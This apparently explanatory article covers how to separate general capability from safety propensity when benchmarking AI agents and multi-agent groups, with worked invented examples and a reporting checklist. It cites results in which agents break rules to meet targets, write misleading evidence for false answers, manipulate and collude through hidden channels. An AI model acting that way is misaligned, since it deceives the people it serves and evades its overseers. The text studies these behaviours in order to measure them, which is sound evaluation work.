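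The right summary of a team's capability depends on how its members' work combines. The minimum suits a convoy, which travels at the speed of its slowest ship, and the maximum suits a quiz team, which needs only one person who knows the answer. Many tasks are less clear-cut, such as the joint-output test. Output there adds up across agents, which favours the mean, but one agent that never replies can hold up everyone who needs its information.

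The driver trained on American rules and the one trained on Indian rules were copies of the same model, so no summary of capability would have predicted their clash.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by changing one member of the group at a time. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six environments. One environment is a six-player public goods game in which the tested model always plays with the same panel of five cheaper models. Any difference between two tested models' scores then comes from the models themselves or from how the panel reacts to them, and the relevant capability is that of the tested model. The result still applies only to that panel, because a model that exploits five weak partners might cooperate with five strong ones.

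When each model is tested against a copy of itself, both sides change from one model to the next. If a more capable model is both better at persuading and harder to persuade, its score might be no higher than a weaker model's. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasion, three of which originally had the model persuade copies of itself. To avoid this problem, the study gave every model the same listener, GPT-4.1-mini. It also left out tournaments, in which a model's score depends on which other models are playing.

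### Tests that share a name

Two tests that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, which social scientists call convergent validity. Tests of different things should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues applied both ideas to 56 capability and safety benchmarks, none of which involves a multi-turn conversation.

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the reverse problem, since tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed about as well as tests of the same ability. Accuracy on BBQ, the social-bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is bad, because two benchmarks may define a concept in different but reasonable ways.

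Weak agreement can also arise because a test fails to separate the models. Li and colleagues compared four agent-safety benchmarks across twelve models and found no evidence of agreement. But ten of the models resisted every attack on InjecAgent, and the main calculation left out one of the other two, Llama 4 Maverick, because a result was missing. The remaining eleven models had attack success rates of 0%, except for one at 2%, so InjecAgent gave almost no ranking to compare with the other benchmarks.

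The other three did separate the models, but some of their rankings differed sharply. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target, but the safest on AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions.

Noise can make tests disagree too, and researchers can correct for it if they know how reliable each test is. They split a test's questions in half at random, see how well the two halves agree, and estimate from this the reliability of the whole test. If tests a and b have reliabilities r_a and r_b and an observed correlation of ρ, the estimate without noise is

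ρ/√(r_a r_b).

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their observed correlation is 0.25, the estimated correlation after correcting for noise is 0.28, so noise explains little of a low correlation between fairly reliable tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on fifteen models. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

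Differences between the tasks are a better explanation. Some of the nine tests involve honest argument, such as persuading someone to eat less meat, while others involve manipulation, such as talking someone into handing over money. Scores on the five tests of honest persuasion were moderately correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56, but scores on the three reliable tests of manipulation were hardly correlated at all.

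Zaman and colleagues also found that manipulation rankings agreed little across five of their environments, with an average correlation of 0.055. They suggest that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six models, since Fisher's interval around a correlation of zero would run from −0.81 to +0.81.

The manipulation scores also measure different behaviour in each setting. In the public goods game, the score is the share of its tokens that a model keeps. In a debate, it depends on whether the model moves a panel of jurors towards a false claim. In a sales conversation, it is the share of the model's answers to a customer's questions that are false or misleading. A model could be selfish with tokens but honest with customers, and a skilled debater might be neither selfish nor dishonest when it has a choice.

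Two tests may agree only because both reward capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the test about eating meat and one that asks models to change a listener's opinion on a social or political issue. After they removed the part of each ranking that general capability could predict, the correlation fell to −0.01. Across the eight reliable tests, removing capability lowered the average agreement from 0.25 to 0.15.

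In one manipulation test, capability and persuasion scores had a correlation of −0.57, but this may not mean that capability reduces persuasiveness, because the more capable models also declined the task more often. Each model had to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for a false answer, and its score was the share of paragraphs after which the listener gave that answer. Models declined by either refusing outright or correcting the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs.

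When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that argued for the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%, and the more capable models now ranked higher. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each model was scored on a different set of paragraphs. Still, capability appears to lower the score if declining to deceive counts as a failure to persuade, and to raise it otherwise.

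## How to report a capability-adjusted result

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark on groups of agents, each group made up of copies of one model. The agents get 100 chances to help one another, and the score is the number they take. The developer has results for six earlier models, with general capability scores from 1 to 6, and for a new model with a general capability score of 7.

| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (new) |
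|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation score | 30 | 38 | 50 | 52 | 66 | 70 | 76 |

The developer can truthfully say that the new model has the best score so far. To claim that the model is more cooperative than expected for its capability, the developer first needs to predict its score from its capability.

### The distance from a fitted line

Researchers who study image recognition had the same problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers on a standard set of photographs and on other sets collected in different ways. Classifiers that did better on the standard set usually did better on the others too, so a good result on an unfamiliar set was weak evidence that a classifier was robust to the change in photographs.

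In their example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard set to 75% on the new one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line to 78 classifiers trained without any special method for robustness. The line gives the accuracy β(x) to expect on the new photographs from a classifier with accuracy x on the standard ones. They defined a classifier's effective robustness as its distance from this line:

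effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard photographs).

Among the more accurate classifiers, even those furthest above the line beat its prediction by only one or two percentage points, and most of them had been trained on far more data than usual.

The same calculation works for cooperation. The least-squares line through the six earlier models is

predicted score = 22.4 + 8.17 × capability.

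The trend predicts a score of 79.6 for a capability of 7, so although the new model's score of 76 is a record, it is 3.6 points below the trend.

That doesn't show that the new model is less cooperative than expected, because the earlier models also scatter around the line. The 95% prediction interval extends on either side of the prediction by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

Here s is the typical scatter around the line (2.7 points), n is the number of earlier models, x̄ is their average capability (3.5), and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average (17.5). With six models, t is 2.78. The result is 2.78 × 2.7 × √(1 + 0.17 + 0.70), or about 10 points. A new model that followed the trend could score from about 69 to 90, so the developer hasn't shown that the new model is above or below the trend.

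### Where the line can mislead

A new frontier model is usually more capable than every model used to fit the line, so its predicted score is an extrapolation. The prediction interval allows for some extra uncertainty outside the fitted range, but it assumes the trend stays straight. This trend must bend before capability reaches 10, where the line would predict a score of 104 out of 100.

Taori and colleagues avoided impossible predictions by fitting their lines to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy as a proportion. With the same transformation, the prediction for the new cooperation model is 77.6 and the shortfall shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.6. Six models are too few to show whether the fit is better with or without the transformation.

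Sometimes the trend between capability and score bends sharply. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while more accurate ones improved rapidly. A line fitted only to the weaker classifiers would have predicted almost no improvement, so the stronger ones would all have seemed remarkably robust. Fitting a line to GovSim results could lead to the same mistake, because more than half of the models tested in 2024 lost the shared resource almost at once.

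The developer also has to finalize the line before testing the new model. Including the new model in the fit lowers the prediction from 79.6 to 77.9, because the model's own score pulls the line towards itself.

The adjusted score also depends on which earlier models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues could fit theirs to classifiers that had received no robustness training, but nearly all released chat models have received some safety training. A line through those models already includes the effect of past safety work, so a developer whose safety work keeps up the usual pace will get an adjusted score of about zero. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If such a technique became standard, it would steepen the line, and adjusted scores would no longer reflect its benefit.

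Different groups of models can also need separate fitted lines. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fitted one line to each of two groups of classifiers, which were trained on different image collections. Developers' training methods are an obvious source of such differences among language models. Six models are too few to give each model family its own baseline, but *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 and did so when estimating how size and release date relate to safety violations.

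Errors in the capability score carry over into the adjusted result. Each unit of capability raises the predicted cooperation score by 8.17 points. If the new model's true capability is 6.5, the prediction falls to 75.5 and the model is slightly above the trend.

Random errors in the earlier models' capability scores flatten the line. If a fifth of the variation in measured capability were noise, the true slope would be about 10.2 points per unit instead of 8.17. A model whose true capability is two units above the panel's average would then tend to score about 4 points above the line. A developer could present those 4 points as safety progress, although they come entirely from capability that the adjustment failed to remove.

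### The same model with and without a safety method

Suppose the developer applies a safety method to the model with a capability of 2, and its cooperation score rises from 38 to 50. If a new test shows its capability is still 2, capability can't explain the gain. A model on the line would need a capability of about 3.4 to score 50.

Capability has to be tested after safety training, since the training can change what a model can do. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) evaluates its training method on four agent-safety benchmarks and three benchmarks of tool use and planning, and runs everything three times. The repeats matter because some safety scores are much noisier than others. For Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points on one benchmark's attack success rate and 3.6 points on AgentHarm's harm score.

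In the invented case, suppose the developer ran each version five times and the scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% interval for the 12-point gain would be about 6 to 18 points, which is good evidence that the method worked.

Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness, and they want a method to improve both relative and effective robustness. A method can improve one without the other. In a test with video frames, classifiers trained on deliberately distorted images were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate in that test than ResNet-50 without the training.

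A safety method could have the same effect on agents. If it reduced the model's capability from 2 to 1 and its cooperation score from 38 to 35, the model would move to 4.4 points above the line even though it helped less often.

Comparing a model with and without a method supports the claim that the method caused the difference, but only for that model and that test. The method might have no effect on the model with a capability of 7, because that model already helps in most cases.

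A new model usually differs from its predecessor in both capability and safety training. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product lines through the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour became less common in five lines and more common in four, with increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. These results are useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but they don't show whether capability or safety training caused the changes.

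Comparing only two releases can also misrepresent a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write code that works and how often they write code that is secure. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap widened in the middle releases before narrowing in the newest, so someone who compared only the first and last releases would have wrongly concluded that progress was steady.

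### Partial rank correlation

A researcher may want to know whether two safety scores have anything in common apart from capability. For example, models that cooperate on the invented benchmark may also keep their promises in another test, but perhaps only because capable models do well on both.

Partial rank correlation removes the part of each ranking that capability predicts. Wang and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

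1. Rank the models by capability and by each of the two scores, giving tied models the average of the ranks they share.
2. For each score, fit a line that predicts a model's rank from its capability rank.
3. Subtract each predicted rank from the actual rank to get a residual.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

The method fails at the last step for the six earlier models. They rank in the same order by cooperation as by capability, so every cooperation residual is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

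Replacing the model at capability 2 with its safety-trained version, which scores 50, makes the calculation possible. The table adds invented results for promise-keeping.

| Capability | Cooperation score | Cooperation rank | Residual | Promises kept | Promise rank | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | −0.07 | 55% | 2 | 0.29 |
| 2 (safety-trained) | 50 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 70% | 4 | 1.57 |
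| 3 | 50 | 2.5 | −0.51 | 48% | 1 | −2.14 |
| 4 | 52 | 4 | 0.01 | 66% | 3 | −0.86 |
| 5 | 66 | 5 | 0.04 | 74% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 70 | 6 | 0.07 | 81% | 6 | 0.71 |

The two sets of residuals have a rank correlation of 0.94, but this result depends entirely on the safety-trained model. Removing that model makes the coefficient undefined again, so the correlation is weak evidence that the two tests share a great deal beyond capability.

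Ranking also discards the size of the differences between residuals. The model at capability 3 scored about 3 points above the original fitted line, yet here it has the lowest cooperation residual, only because the safety-trained model matched it. The four smallest cooperation residuals are all within 0.1 of zero, but the last step ranks them as if their differences were meaningful.

The method is more useful with a larger panel of models. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether safety scores predict success at simulated customer-service tasks. After they adjusted for knowledge-test results, no partial correlation exceeded 0.23 in either direction. But with about 19 models, the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the result doesn't show that safety and success are unrelated.

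Wang and colleagues tested whether a coefficient could be due to chance by shuffling one set of residuals 99,999 times and counting how often the shuffled data gave a coefficient at least as large. They also advise researchers to say what a capability measure omits. Their own measure omits planning, for example, so two safety scores that both depend on planning skill could still show a partial correlation.

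Adjusted ranks can also show which factors besides capability matter. In Wang and colleagues' larger panel, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of that in resistance to jailbreaks. However, a partial correlation describes a panel of models, so it can't support a claim that any particular model is safe.

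### Counting only what the agents can do

A more direct way to compare propensities is to count only the chances to help that a model has shown it could take. In the invented benchmark, an experimenter could pause the run at each chance, ask a copy of the agent in neutral terms who needs what, and tell the copy to send it. The chance would count toward the agent's score only if the copy succeeded.

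| Model | Chances it could take | Chances it took | Share taken when able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 2 | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| Capability 2, safety-trained | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| Capability 7 | 95 | 76 | 80% |

The last column suggests that the safety method made the weaker model more willing to help. If the method had only improved the model's skill, so that it could take 79 chances and still took 63% of them, its raw score would also have been 50. The conditional score distinguishes these explanations because it would have stayed at 63% if only skill had improved.

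The comparison between the safety-trained model and the new one is less reliable, because the 95 chances that the new model could take probably include harder ones, on which even a willing agent might give up. A fairer comparison would use only the chances both models could take.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares successive models in this way. It includes only combinations of task and surrounding software where both models meet its criteria for completeness and capability. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, 719 combinations qualified. Over four runs, 227 combinations showed a compromise with the older model but none with the newer one, and seven showed the reverse. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the newer model's better record, because it met the capability criteria on all of these combinations.

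*V³AST-Bench* warns that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of training. They also leave out the tasks that only the newer model can do, where a more capable model could cause new kinds of harm. A conditional score supports the claim that one model is more inclined than another to behave safely on tasks both can do.

### What an adjusted score leaves out

Adjusting for capability can remove competence that matters, as with the stroke drug. Suppose the developer's method teaches agents to keep track of requests, a skill that the capability measure also tests. The model's measured capability might then rise from 2 to 3.4, where the line predicts a score of about 50, and the method's benefit would vanish from the adjusted result. A capability measure used for adjustment should therefore exclude the skills the method is meant to teach.

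An adjusted score also does not measure the level of risk. The safety-trained model is 11.3 points above the line and the new model is 3.6 points below it, but groups running on the safety-trained model help in 50 cases out of 100, while groups running on the new model help in 76. A hospital choosing agents to pass on patients' records should look at how often the groups help.

Even a raw score is a poor guide to how much harm will occur in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which leave out how often a situation arises and how bad the outcome would be. In their own test of replies to teenagers in mental-health crises, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%, in one category. Yu and colleagues still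 estimated that the potential harm was about 14 times as great with GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assumed that many more teenagers use its platform. They present the estimate as an illustration, since nobody observed the harm itself.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to check a capability-adjusted result, with entries for the invented new model.

| Item | Example |
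|---|---|
| Raw score | 76 out of 100, averaged over five runs |
| Scripted ceiling and trivial baseline | 100 for a program that always helps; 20 for one that acts at random |
| Attempts and completions | Tried to help on 79 chances and succeeded on 76 |
| Capability measure | Average of named benchmarks; 7, give or take 0.5 |
| Correlation with capability | 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.00; 8.17 points per unit |
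| Model panel | Six earlier models, with versions, developers and test dates |
| Group composition | Four copies of one model, with the same tools and instructions |
| Adjusted result | 3.6 points below the prediction of 79.6; the interval is 69 to 90 |
| Claim intended | Groups running on this model help more often than groups running on earlier ones; the data show no departure from the capability trend |

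The ceiling and the baseline let readers judge how high or low the raw score is. A score of 30, for example, is less impressive if random actions score 20. A trivial baseline can also expose a faulty metric, as a program that always answers "unsafe" did for R-Judge.

Attempts and completions need separate entries because the harm or help that occurs is the product of the two. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes dividing results further into what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what complied with policy, and what someone outside the system verified. For collusion, *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, records whether agents used a private channel and whether they gained an advantage. It counts using the channel without gaining an advantage as attempted collusion, and gaining an advantage without detectable coordination as hidden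 collusion, though agents might also gain one by luck or skill.

The number of samples per problem can also change the result. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that Google's models significantly narrowed the gap between working and secure code with 50 samples per problem, but not with one. The one-sample score shows whether a single answer is likely to be secure, while the 50-sample score shows whether at least one of 50 is. The study recommends reporting both.

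A report should give the slope as well as the correlation. A correlation of 0.99 shows that the models lie close to a line, but it would be just as high if each unit of capability added only a tenth of a point to the score. In that case, a developer could raise the score very little by training a more capable model.

A group's composition includes its resources as well as its models. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends comparing a group with a strong single agent that has the same total budget for computation and tools as the group. Otherwise, a group of four may do better only because it has four times as many tries.

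Stating the claim lets a reader check whether the analysis supports it. A developer who wants to say that a safety method worked needs to compare the model with and without it. The model's distance from the line can't support that claim, because any difference between the new model and earlier ones could have caused it.

### Building the adjustment into the benchmark

Ren and colleagues expect such reporting norms to fail. Once a metric becomes popular, researchers who can raise their scores with a more capable model have a reason to break a rule such as holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. For example, RMS calibration error leaves out the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy.

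The history of robustness research supports their pessimism. Taori and colleagues complained in 2020 that papers typically claimed better robustness because accuracy on a robustness test had gone up, and Ren and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2024.

Benchmark builders should exclude capability by design where they can. Of the four methods, the conditional score is the best candidate, because the scoring program can apply it every time without relying on the restraint of the person reporting the result. For groups of agents, however, this design depends on a good test of what each agent could have done. If the copy of an agent in the neutral test gets a reminder that the original never had, the benchmark will count the original's forgetting as unwillingness.

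A test designed to measure something other than general ability can stop doing so as models change. The photographs in ImageNet-A were difficult for the leading classifiers of their time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that such tests may once have captured something distinct from general ability. However, they found a 97.9% correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-A and ordinary accuracy. Researchers could discover this only by measuring the correlation again. Reporting the correlation is therefore a way to check whether such a design still works, as well as a substitute for one. Ren and colleagues recommend both designing tests this way and reporting the correlation.

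*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) proposes that benchmark builders publish a machine-readable card for each scored task, so that repositories compare results only when the test conditions are compatible. A leaderboard could use similar cards to automatically reject any entry without a capability score, and show the adjusted score beside the raw one. A company could still quote only the raw score in an advertisement, but its competitors and customers could look up the adjusted one.

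### Current practice

Published standards for documenting benchmarks mostly cover how a test was run. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, as covering prompts, sampling, access to tools, the software around the model, and limits on resources. These details help others repeat a test, but they don't separate capability from propensity.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for safety benchmarks, including stating which risks a benchmark omits, quantifying uncertainty, and recording the exact version of each model. None of the ten is to report a correlation with capability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which organises published results into standard records, warns of another kind of safetywashing, where developers present complete paperwork as evidence of a rigorous test.

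Benchmark papers often omit even basic documentation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain.

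Many agent benchmarks also lack the data needed to adjust for capability. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measure only safety, so they can't show whether a safe agent could also do useful work. Among the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% test a model alone and in a single exchange.

Research on groups of agents is in a somewhat better position. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent system security, identified 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Sixteen of them test a defence as well as an attack, so researchers can compare the same agents with and without the defence.

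*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agent products and found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Nine reported capability benchmarks, often without comparable information about safety. Developers describe a system and its tests in a document called a system card, and only four products had one that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

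Some developer may have published a capability-adjusted result for a group of agents, but these counts make it unlikely that doing so is common practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic tests of agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised, and evidence on collusion and correlated failures among agents as still limited. For most products, a customer would have to run the tests before filling in the table above.
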